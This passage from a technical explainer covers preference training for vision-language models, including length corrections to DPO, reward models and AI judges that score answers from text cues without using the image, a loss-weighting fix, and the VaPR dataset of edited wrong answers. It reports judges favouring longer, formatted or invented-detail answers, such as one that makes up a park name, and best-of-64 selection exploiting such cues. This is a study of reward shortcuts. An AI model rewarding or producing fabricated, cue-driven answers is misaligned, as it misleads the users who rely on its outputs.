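$$\beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big) + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because, when the chosen answer is longer, the added term provides part of the margin, so the pair has less influence on the model. With $\alpha = 0.005$, a gap of 20 tokens adds 0.1, the same amount the uniform shift contributed earlier. When the chosen answer is shorter, the term is negative and the pair has more influence.

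Length normalisation instead divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens:

$$\beta\left(\frac{h(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

A uniform shift now contributes $\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 0$ at any length. SimPO, also from 2024, uses an average too but drops the reference model, so an answer's score is $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / |y|$.

When only one word depends on the image, averaging log-ratios over all tokens dilutes that word's contribution, especially in long responses. If the word is "four" and its log-ratio is 2, it adds 0.25 to the average of an eight-token sentence but only 0.02 to the average of a 100-token description.

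SamPO keeps the sum but uses the same number of tokens from each answer. If $T_m$ is the length of the shorter answer, it draws $T_m$ tokens at random from the longer one:

$$\beta\left(\sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t})} - \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t})}\right), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = T_m$$

$S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sets of sampled positions, and each probability still depends on the input and all earlier tokens. A uniform shift cancels here too, but the sample can leave out the wrong token. If each word counts as one token, the correct sentence about the planes has eight tokens and the one about white trails has 18. SamPO samples eight of those 18, so it would include the wrong number, "seven", only 44% of the time.

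Lu and colleagues used two text models to compare these losses on UltraFeedback. The win rate in the table is from AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers and corrects the score for length.

| Loss | Tulu 2 13B: answer length (tokens) | Five-benchmark average | Win rate (%) | Llama 3 8B: answer length (tokens) | Five-benchmark average | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 49.7 | 10.0 | 421 | 61.1 | 22.9 |
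| DPO | 372 | 52.8 | 15.0 | 422 | 62.8 | 23.2 |
| Length penalty | 250 | 52.6 | 13.4 | 377 | 61.8 | 27.4 |
| SimPO | 336 | 50.5 | 7.8 | 375 | 64.1 | 31.3 |
| SamPO | 339 | 53.0 | 17.6 | 375 | 64.2 | 32.0 |

DPO lengthened Tulu 2's answers by 42% but left Llama 3's unchanged, perhaps because Llama 3 had already gone through preference training. SamPO had the best win rate for both models, though its developers ran the comparison. The penalty removed all of Tulu 2's extra length. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which repeated DPO over several rounds, it reduced the average answer length by only about 6%, from 1,709 to 1,613.

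A model's answers can become much longer or shorter even when length cancels in the margin. On a dialogue dataset, Lu and colleagues found that SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Where the preferred answer was "I'll give you the links.", SimPO's was "Sure!". On another dataset, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens compared with 54.

There is less evidence for models that use images. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), DPO on image-understanding preferences raised the average answer length from 32.7 to 34.9 words, while a length-normalised version raised it to 33.2. Longer answers also tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.50). But the ordinary DPO model also had the best accuracy on short-answer questions, where extra detail can't help, so its improvement did not come only from length. Its score per word rose from 0.076 to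 0.079, while the normalised version's stayed at 0.076. Normalisation may have removed some useful learning along with the extra words.

### When the cue is wording

None of these corrections helps with the reworded planes pair, where both answers have eight words but only the chosen one opens with "There are". If the answers also have the same number of tokens, the length penalty is zero, averaging divides both log-ratios by the same number, and SamPO uses every token. The model can still lower the loss by making "There are" more probable. SimPO has the same problem because its average includes the opening words.

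The two-model experiment by Curci and colleagues confirms this, because they trained with the length-normalised loss throughout. They also derived how well a single feature predicts the label when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, independently of each other:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|p_c - p_r\big|$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected answers with the feature. If 70% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones open with "There are", the opening predicts the label with 75% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. Using more models can, if the models that favour a given phrase don't always write the chosen answer.

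Developers can correct for a wording cue in the loss once they have identified it. Ferrara and colleagues add the term $\theta(\delta_w - \delta_l)$ to the DPO margin, where $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has the declared feature and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is a bias estimated during training. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names in signatures, and about half of the lengthening that DPO caused on a dataset with real annotators. But the names indicated both gender and race, and when the researchers declared only one of these, the model kept its preference for the other.

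Ferrara and colleagues also prove that preference labels can't show whether a feature makes answers better or all annotators just favour it, because both explanations give every vote the same probability. So someone has to decide which features shouldn't count. This is easy for an opening such as "There are", but harder for length, because a longer description of an image may also contain more correct information.

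## Reward models and judges that score without using the image

A preference dataset may also contain cues that nobody has thought to look for. The text-only test checks for all of them at once. Researchers remove the images, train a model to predict which answer was chosen, and measure its accuracy on new pairs. If the chosen answer could not be predicted without the images, the model would be right about half the time.

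Li, Wen and colleagues ran this test on VLFeedback (labels from AI ratings), POVID (from inserted errors) and RLHF-V (from human corrections). They turned the VLM InternVL2-8B into a reward model by replacing its next-word prediction layer with one that outputs a single number, then trained it with the Bradley-Terry formula to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. The test pairs came from the same datasets but shared no images with the training pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each version ordered correctly.

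| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

The reward model trained and tested without images was at most 1.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one. This alone doesn't prove that the ordinary model ignored the images, since it could have learned from them what the text-only model learned from the wording. The second row is more direct evidence, because taking images away at test time from a model trained with them lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 to 4.6 points.

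Some text-only accuracy is legitimate, because a judge can tell without the image that an answer contradicts itself or misses the question. VLFeedback's ratings also cover helpfulness and ethics, which depend partly on the text. Text-only accuracy on POVID is harder to explain this way, because its rejected answers are deliberately wrong about the image.

Length explains little of the result, since balancing the test sets for length hardly lowered text-only accuracy. Another cue is the irrelevant descriptions in POVID's rejected answers. When the researchers reworded one pair, the models with and without images both failed on it, but one pair isn't enough to tell how much of the 99.5% comes from this cue.

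### When the cues stop working

If a reward model has learned to recognise correct answers, it should also work on pairs from another dataset. Li, Wen and colleagues tested each ordinary reward model, with images, on all three datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

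Average accuracy was 91.4% on the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the others. Using 3,000 VLFeedback instructions instead of 79,000 lowered accuracy on the other two datasets only slightly, from 79.3% to 78.8%.

The model trained on POVID did worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Length may be part of the reason, since chosen answers are usually shorter in POVID and longer in RLHF-V. But chosen answers are usually longer in VLFeedback too, and the model trained on it still reached 89.5% on POVID, so that model can't have relied mainly on length.

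Li, Wen and colleagues defined shortcut-failure degradation to measure how much text cues drive the scores. They train a text-only reward model on the same dataset as the ordinary model, then use the text-only model to split a test set from a different dataset into pairs it ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. The degradation is the ordinary model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

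Suppose the text-only model is right on 60 of 100 pairs. If the model with images is right on 51 of those 60 (85%) and on 18 of the other 40 (45%), the degradation is the difference, 40 points. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the degradation would be zero. Across the six combinations of training and test data, the measured values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

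The measure probably overstates the role of text cues somewhat. Some pairs are hard for any model or mislabeled, and both models will tend to fail on these whether or not they use the same cues.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues also used the text-only model to change the training. They train two reward models side by side from the same starting point, one with images and one without. For each pair, let $L$ be the loss of the model with images and $L_t$ the loss of the text-only model:

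$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(v, q, y_w) - r(v, q, y_l)\big), \qquad L_t = -\log \sigma\big(r_t(q, y_w) - r_t(q, y_l)\big)$$

A pair teaches the model to use the image when the text can't predict the label but the image can, so that $L_t$ is large and $L$ small. The rule therefore weights each pair by the text-only model's share of the total loss:

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

The model that receives images then trains on $w \cdot L$ instead of $L$, with $w$ treated as a fixed number at each step. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than before.

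If the model with images has a loss of 0.3 on each of two pairs, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.74 on both. On the first pair, the text-only model has a loss of 1.2 (a probability of 0.30), so the weight is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. On the second, its loss is 0.1 (a probability of 0.90), so the weight is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The first pair, which the text-only model gets wrong, counts 3.2 times as much as the second.

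An argument from information theory gives the weight a meaning. The average loss of a well-trained model approximates the uncertainty about the label that remains once the model has its input. Call this uncertainty $H$ for the text alone, and let $\rho$ be the share of it that the image removes. The loss with the image is then about $(1-\rho)H$, and

$$w \approx \frac{H}{(1-\rho)H + H} = \frac{1}{2-\rho}$$

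On average, the weight is 0.5 if the image adds nothing and 1 if it removes all doubt. A single pair's weight can fall below 0.5, as in the example with 0.25, when the text-only model happens to do better on that pair.

The weighting rule can limit the damage from a wrong label, but does not remove it. Suppose annotators mark "six planes" as the chosen answer for the photograph of four planes. If the wording gives no clue to the label, the text-only loss is about 0.7. A reward model that counts correctly gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.1, so its loss is 2.3 and the pair's weight falls to 0.7/3.0 = 0.23. The pair's influence on training is its weight times the probability the model gives to the opposite label, or 0.23 × 0.9 = 0.21. The useful pair, with weight 0.8, has the same influence, 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.21. Without weights, the mislabelled pair would have about 3.5 times as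 much influence as the useful one.

This protection works only if the model can already count. Early in training, the model with images and the text-only model both have losses of about 0.7, so the mislabelled pair gets the same weight as any other. If the model with images later memorises the wrong label and the text-only model doesn't, the weight rises, just as it would for a pair that depends on the image. Li, Wen and colleagues trained on the data only once, which leaves less opportunity to memorise labels.

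Public preference datasets can contain enough bad labels to make a reward model less accurate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, added five public datasets, including VLFeedback, POVID and RLAIF-V, to their own training data for a reward model. Its combined accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 79.4% to 75.5%, which they attribute to noise in the public data. When they filtered and relabelled the public data before adding it, accuracy instead rose from 79.4% to 80.5%. The relabelling included reversing labels that strongly conflicted with the scores of several existing reward models. If those models rely on the same text cue, this step could also reverse correct labels.

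For the 8-billion-parameter model, weighting the pairs raised average accuracy across datasets by 10.4 points, from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy within the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation decreased in all six combinations. The gain across datasets was 6.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

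Li, Wen and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers that InternVL2-8B generated for each question. GPT-4o graded the selected answers on three benchmarks. MM-Vet tests skills such as recognising objects and reading text, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V tests for hallucinations.

| Selection by | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
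| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, weighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, weighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, weighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The standard RLHF-V reward model ordered 87% of its own test pairs correctly, but selecting the answer it scored highest out of 64 lowered the MM-Vet score to 39.9, from 43.4 with no selection. Among 64 answers, at least one is likely to contain a lot of any cue the reward model has learned, and selection favours that answer.

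Weighting improved all nine results, though some gains were small. The choice of dataset mattered at least as much. On MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, the standard model trained on VLFeedback beat the weighted models trained on POVID and RLHF-V.

Selecting answers with a reward model can still hurt newer models' scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write four answers per question. Choosing among them with Skywork-VL Reward lowered the model's MM-Vet score from 57.8 to 54.9, while choosing with their own reward model raised it to 58.7.

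### How a judge arrives at a score

A reward model that outputs a single number, like the ones above, is called scalar or discriminative. It is fast but doesn't explain its score. A generative judge writes a critique and then a verdict. It may be a reward model trained for this purpose or an AI judge, which is a general model such as GPT-4o prompted to compare or grade answers. The critique shows people which details the judge considered, but the critique's quality depends on how well the judge understands the image. Some reward models produce both a critique and a number. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes one that needed only 3% of the training data collected for the project.

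Claim-by-claim checking divides an answer into separate statements and compares each with the image. In the planes example, "seven planes" is false but "each leaves a bright white trail" may be true, and a single score for the whole answer would mix the two. Open models produce RLAIF-V's labels using a divide-and-conquer procedure of this kind. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the limited ability of those models reduces the quality of the labels.

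Combining the claims into one score can create a new length cue. If the score is the share of claims that are true, an answer with one true and one false claim gets 50%, and adding three obviously true claims about the sky raises it to 80%. Counting only false claims removes this benefit, but then an answer that says almost nothing does best.

*ViLBench* (2025) compared scoring each step of an answer's reasoning with scoring the whole answer. Neither method was consistently better, and stronger VLMs were not always better judges.

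### Benchmarks for reward models

Benchmarks for reward models measure how often a model prefers the same answer as human annotators. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) has 1,247 answer pairs that cover general instructions, hallucinations and reasoning. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected 5,211 pairs with expert labels in six areas, including knowledge, safety and questions about images. The best models they tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72%. MM-RLHF-RewardBench is smaller, with 170 pairs.

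Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published the first five rows of scores below in April 2026. The last row is from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), in which Li, Fan and colleagues trained a scalar reward model without human preference labels.

| Model | Type | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AI judge | 65.8 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
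| GPT-5.2 | AI judge | 70.2 | 75.3 | 68.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Scalar | 73.1 | 74.4 | 65.9 |
| BaseReward | Scalar | 82.2 | 72.8 | 91.8 |
| DT2IT-MRM | Scalar | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Li, Fan and colleagues, 32B | Scalar | 72.4 | 73.3 | – |

Scalar models with 7 or 8 billion parameters thus do better on these tests than a much more capable general model. But some published scores are unreliable. BaseReward's reported scores are higher than DT2IT-MRM's in all three parts of VL-RewardBench but lower overall, which is impossible if both models were tested on the same pairs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues could not rerun BaseReward because its developers haven't released it.

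Researchers who re-evaluated R1-Reward, which writes critiques, found that its published evaluation always listed the chosen answer first, so a judge that picked the first answer every time would have scored 100%. With the evaluation corrected, R1-Reward scored 50.8% on VL-RewardBench, although some of its outputs repeated endlessly and gave no readable verdict.

A reward model can score well on a correct evaluation by relying on a text cue such as length. Li, Fan and colleagues added a small scoring layer to frozen Qwen3-VL models of different sizes. On the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter version was right on 99.8% of pairs and the 8-billion-parameter version on 18.7%. The two versions had learned opposite preferences about length, which largely determines the result on those pairs.

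Studies disagree on whether these benchmarks predict how well a reward model selects answers. Li, Fan and colleagues report that earlier work on VL-RewardBench found a correlation above 0.9 between the accuracy of generative judges and their success at choosing answers to one set of exam questions. But when Li, Fan and colleagues tested scalar models, a higher benchmark score didn't predict better selection. Two versions trained on different halves of the same data scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench.

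Choosing among many answers also differs from comparing two. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces a test for this, with 240 questions about images and human rankings of eight answers to each.

### Removing or swapping the judge's image

Researchers can also apply the text-only test to a finished judge by comparing its verdicts with and without the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) did this with six models in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a 2024 benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human preferences on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%. No model gained more than about 4 points from the image on either benchmark.

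Zou and colleagues found that the judges preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. In one example, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly states that the image doesn't show the name, and the other invents a name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name could not be determined.

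To measure the preference for informative answers, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, human annotators preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs. GPT-4o as a judge agreed with them on only 26.3% of these pairs, compared with 85.3% of the rest, a gap of 59 points. The gap was still 44.6 points among pairs with answers of similar length, so length can't account for most of it. Some of the gap may not be due to a preference for informative answers, because pairs in which people chose the less informative answer may be harder to judge or more often mislabelled.

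BIRCH is a judging method similar to claim-by-claim checking. The judge first corrects details in both answers that conflict with the image, then merges the corrected answers into one text and compares the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. In a timing test with another model, it took about twice as long. On the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, agreement rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance. The judge makes the corrections itself, so any false detail it accepts ends up in the merged text.

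Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 judges by changing the image behind a single answer. Each judge gave a score $y$ from 1 to 10 with the right image and a score $\hat{y}$ after the researchers had replaced it. Their measure is the average of

$$\frac{\max(0,\ y - \hat{y})}{y - 1}$$

If the score falls from 9 to 7, the value is 2/8 = 0.25. A judge whose score always falls to 1 gets a value of 1. The average over all judges was 0.29 with a black image and 0.52 with an unrelated one.

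| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 (with reasoning) | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The best judges clearly respond to the image, and general ability doesn't explain the differences between judges. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, lowered its scores less than the 7-billion version did. Some judges improved when the prompt required them to inspect the question, image and answer separately. Qwen3-VL-8B's average over all the tests in the benchmark rose from 0.66 to 0.73, while LLaVA-Critic-7B's hardly changed.

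A low score on a test of image grounding doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) compared two kinds of test across nine judges. One edits the image so that the correct verdict changes and checks whether the judge's verdict changes too. The other inserts a visual error into the answer and checks whether the judge detects it. In 27 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge detected errors better than it could have without the image. On one dataset, Llama-3.2-Vision found every inserted error but scored zero on the test with edited images. Judges may therefore see a detail but not use it in their verdicts.

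A changed verdict does not prove that the judge used what the image shows. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) had 13 judges label sentences as figurative or literal and told them to ignore any attached image. Adding a matching image changed 15.9% of the labels and adding a misleading one changed 14.7%, but accuracy barely changed. Swapping the image for another is a better test than removing the image, because an image is present both times.

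### Preferences for length, order and formatting

Judges also have biases unrelated to images, and these can carry over into preference data built from their verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, judges chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time when they picked a winner but people saw a tie. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. Lee and colleagues found that VLMs also often preferred a wordier version of an answer with the same meaning, and tended to give their own answers higher scores.

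The evidence on whether answer order affects judges is mixed. The *PRIMEAPE* judges favoured the first answer in every language and gave the same verdict in both orders for only 62% to 66% of comparisons. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested five text judges, found that order had almost no effect but formatting had a strong one. On 30 pairs with the same content, people preferred the version with headings and lists 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A judge with this preference would label a correct plain sentence as worse than the same sentence in a list.

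Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built their preference data to limit these effects. For most questions, one model writes all the answers, so that the author's style doesn't reveal the label. GPT-5.2 receives a reference answer and scores the candidates twice, once side by side and once individually. A pair enters the dataset only if both rounds favour the same answer. This removes many verdicts that depend on the order of the answers, but it wouldn't remove a preference for length or formatting, which would affect both rounds equally.

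## Making wrong answers by editing right ones

Developers can make a preference pair by taking an answer they already trust and changing a detail so that it becomes wrong. The label follows from how they made the pair. No judge chooses the better answer, so a judge's taste for length or formatting can't affect the label. Wadhawan and colleagues built VaPR this way, aiming to keep length and style the same in both answers.

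### From 665,000 examples to 30,000 pairs

The correct answers come from LLaVA-665K, the data used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5. Wadhawan and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions, requests for an object's bounding-box coordinates, and examples without images, because these gave too little signal about how text and image fit together. They also removed questions about writing in the image, which they considered mainly a matter of image resolution. About 270,000 examples remained.

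They then sorted these into ten task types by looking for keywords in the question. The examples in the table are shortened.

| Task type | What puts a question there | Correct answer | Edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No keyword from another type | Hard wood floors | Carpeted floors |
| Colour | "color" | A green kitchen counter | A yellow kitchen counter |
| Size | "size" | A mini-sized refrigerator | A full-sized refrigerator |
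| Background | "weather", "lighting", "time of" | Rainy, with a wet street | Snowy, with a cold street |
| Counting | "many", "count" | Three motorcycles | Six motorcycles |
| Spatial reasoning | "where", "left", "below" | A cat on its back | A cat on its side |
| Existence | First word such as "is", "are" or "does" | No people in the picture | People in the picture |
| Referential | Keywords from several types, or a comparison | Two people in a kitchen | Five people in a living room |
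| General reasoning | "might", "purpose", "reason" | A cake with a construction scene | A cake with an underwater scene |
| Captioning | "describe", "analyze" | A green jet fighter | A yellow jet fighter |

Keyword sorting is crude. The question about the kitchen counter also contains "where" and "placed", so the stated rule would make it a referential question, but the paper gives it as a colour example.

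Wadhawan and colleagues sampled from each type and had GPT-4o edit the answers. GPT-4o received the question, the correct answer and a prompt written for that type, but not the image. The team argues that language models understand text more reliably than VLMs understand images. The edit also doesn't require the image, because if "four planes" is correct, any other number is wrong. The team wrote separate prompts because a general one often produced irrelevant changes, extra words or a different style.

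The counting prompt includes the rule 'You must only change the "counts"', though GPT-4o may change other words slightly to keep the grammar correct. New counts "must be realistically possible, considering the object they describe". In one example, the correct answer mentions four people near a truck, three in front of it and one in the background. GPT-4o changed "four" to "six" and "three" to "five", so the numbers still add up. If it had changed only one number, a reader could have spotted the wrong answer without the photograph.

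### Keeping the edits varied

A model asked to generate thousands of wrong colours may use a few of them too often. If "blue" were much more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones, training could teach the VLM to avoid "blue". For colours, counts and captions, Wadhawan and colleagues therefore added a penalty list of overused values that GPT-4o must not use.

GPT-4o returns each new value along with the edited answer, and a script updates the list of forbidden values after every ten edits. The paper's step-by-step description puts ten values on the list, but its figure captions mention two. If an edit contains a forbidden value, GPT-4o tries once more. If that also fails, the example goes back into the pool for a later run with a different list. In one case, the correct answer describes a subway train as orange, blue and silver, and the edited answer changes the colors to pink, turquoise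 and white. If black had been on the list, the script would have rejected an edit that used it.

Captions contain many details, so they need two steps. GPT-4o first breaks the caption into triplets, each with an element of the scene, a kind of attribute and the phrase that expresses it. A caption about a jet fighter on display in a city yields, among others:

- airplane, colour, "green jetfighter airplane";
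- buildings, size, "tall buildings";
- truck, spatial relationship, "truck parked nearby on the left side of the road".

There are ten kinds of attribute. The script randomly selects 50% to 75% of the triplets, and GPT-4o changes the phrase in each. For example, the plane becomes yellow and the buildings become short. The penalty list for captions contains kinds of attribute, so that no single kind, such as colour, accounts for most of the changes.

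Long answers therefore differ in many places. The edit distance averages 19 words for answers over 100 tokens and 3 words for shorter ones.

### Cost, human check and an open editor

Generating the data with GPT-4o cost about $300, or one cent per pair. The human comparisons for LLaVA-RLHF cost about 30 cents each.

Three annotators checked each of 500 pairs drawn from all ten types. The annotators, who included the paper's authors, saw the image, the question and both answers, and decided whether the rejected response was a hard negative or too similar to the chosen one. They accepted 97% of the pairs. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 900 of its 30,000 pairs are faulty. Agreement between annotators was 0.86 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

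This is good evidence that the rejected responses are wrong, although outside annotators would have made it stronger. It isn't evidence about shortcut cues, because the annotators were told to ignore length and similarity of wording. They also didn't have to say whether the chosen response was correct. GPT-4o never saw the image, so a mistake in LLaVA-665K would stay in the chosen response.

Some accepted edits may be too subtle to check against a photograph. In one printed pair, the chosen response says people are holding umbrellas against "the pouring rain", while the rejected one says "the light drizzle".

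Wadhawan and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, which sometimes changed one detail but not another that depended on it. For a bathroom with a large bathtub, GPT-4o changed the room to a kitchen and the bathtub to an oven, whereas Qwen3-32B could leave such details inconsistent. The problem was worst in captions and general reasoning, so the team left out those two types, reducing the set from 10,000 examples to 8,000. With Qwen3-32B, the average edit distance was 10 words and the average length gap was 6 tokens, compared with 6 words and 3 tokens for GPT-4o.

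According to the paper, models trained on these pairs reached 99% of the performance of models trained on GPT-4o's. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained models were already close. Averaging the ten benchmark scores gives:

| Model | Before preference training | Qwen3-32B edits (8,000 pairs) | GPT-4o edits (10,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
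| Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.4 | 61.3 | 61.5 |

Before training, LLaVA already had 96% of the best score, and the open editor's pairs produced about 70% of the gain. Neither dataset changed Qwen2.5-VL's average much. The open editor seems to be a usable substitute on the first two models, and part of its shortfall may come from having fewer pairs.

### Which words the loss compares

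Small edits have an advantage that follows directly from the DPO loss. Let $\ell_t(y)$ be the log-ratio of token $t$ in answer $y$, so that the log-ratio of the whole answer, $h(y)$, is the sum of these terms. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have the same length and are identical up to position $k$, where the edit is. The difference in the DPO margin then splits into three parts:

$$h(y_w) - h(y_l) = \sum_{t<k}\big[\ell_t(y_w) - \ell_t(y_l)\big] + \big[\ell_k(y_w) - \ell_k(y_l)\big] + \sum_{t>k}\big[\ell_t(y_w) - \ell_t(y_l)\big]$$

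The first sum is exactly zero because a token's probability depends on the image, the question and the words before it, and these are the same in both answers until the edit. For example, in "There are four planes visible in the image" and "There are six planes visible in the image", the words "There are" add nothing to the margin, however much their probability changes.

The second part compares "four" with "six" after the same words. If training raises the probability of "four" from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers that of "six" from 0.20 to 0.10, the log-ratios are 0.41 and −0.69, so the edit contributes their difference, 1.10.

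The third part doesn't cancel exactly, because "planes" follows "four" in one answer and "six" in the other. If the probability of "planes" rises from 0.80 to 0.82 after "four" and falls from 0.80 to 0.79 after "six", the word adds about 0.04. The remaining words probably add similarly small amounts, since the two contexts differ by only one word. Training therefore acts mostly on the choice between the two numbers.

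By contrast, "Five planes can be seen in the image" differs from the correct answer at the first word, so nothing cancels exactly.

The position of an edit therefore matters as well as its size. Changing "Yes" to "No" at the start of an answer leaves no shared opening. In the jet fighter caption, the first edit comes after eight words, and the long remainder cancels only approximately.

Cancellation doesn't ensure that the model uses the image to choose the number, so the dataset still needs photographs with different correct counts.

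### What the text may still reveal

POVID's rejected responses are also altered versions of correct answers, yet a reward model without images identified nearly all of the chosen responses. Editing a correct answer therefore doesn't ensure that the image is needed to tell the two responses apart. VaPR makes much smaller edits, and its prompts discourage irrelevant additions, but even one unusual word can reveal which response was rejected.

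To support their claim that the pairs are hard, Wadhawan and colleagues cite edit distances, lengths, the human check and the gradual rise in reward accuracy during training, none of which is a text-only test. The gradual rise is some evidence against a very easy cue, but it came from models that had both the text and the images. A text-only test of VaPR should report accuracy for each task type, because an overall average could hide a cue in the colour answers.

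The 79% of VaPR pairs listed as having a longer rejected response may include ties. Both answers have the same number of words in all of the paper's colour examples, so equal lengths are probably common. If half of the 79% were ties, the rejected response would be longer in about 40% of pairs, by an average of two tokens instead of one.

Another of the paper's length figures is probably wrong. For answers of up to 100 tokens, the paper gives an average length gap of 4. But the chosen response is longer by 7 tokens in 19% of these pairs and the rejected one by 1 token in 81%, which gives

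$$0.19 \times 7 + 0.81 \times 1 \approx 2.1$$

A gap of 2 would also fit the overall average of 3, which is impossible if short answers average 4 and long answers average 8.

Any real extra length may come from rarer words, which tokenizers often split into several tokens. The penalty list makes such words more likely. In one pair, the correct answer describes a white living room with white furniture and white elements on a brick wall, and the edited answer makes them all turquoise. In another, pink packages of office supplies become teal.

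Suppose turquoise or teal appeared in 10% of rejected colour answers and 1% of chosen ones. This cue would predict only 54.5% of labels across all colour pairs, by the formula Curci and colleagues derived for a single feature. But an answer containing either colour would be the rejected one about ten times out of eleven. A text-only model could combine many such cues.

Without the penalty list, the colours the editor picks most often would again be a cue that an answer is wrong. It might be better to draw replacements from the colours in the correct answers, at the same frequencies. Each colour would then be about equally common in correct and wrong answers, although an odd combination, such as turquoise elements on a brick wall, could still stand out.

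Other printed pairs contain different hints:

- A question mentions a "dirt cake". The chosen response describes a construction scene on top of it and the rejected one an underwater scene, so the question already favours the construction scene.
- A question asks how many road signs there are, which suggests that there are some. The rejected response claims that there are none.
- The edited jet fighter caption has people "standing in the distance from the yellow plane", a phrase that few writers would choose.

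Sometimes the text hints at the wrong answer. For a question about where a toilet is, the chosen answer is outdoors in the woods, and the rejected answer is a bathroom with white tiles. A model that guessed from the text would probably prefer the bathroom. Such pairs are useful because training on them lowers the probability of a plausible answer that the image contradicts.

LLaVA-1.5 may also be able to lower the loss partly by favouring sentences it was already trained on. Its developers had fine-tuned it on LLaVA-665K, so its training data included many of the chosen responses but not the rejected ones. A text-only reward model trained from scratch could not use this cue, so testing for it would require LLaVA-1.5 itself with the images removed.

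### When the correct answer becomes less likely

People often object to training on nearly identical answers because DPO can make the correct one less probable. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios.

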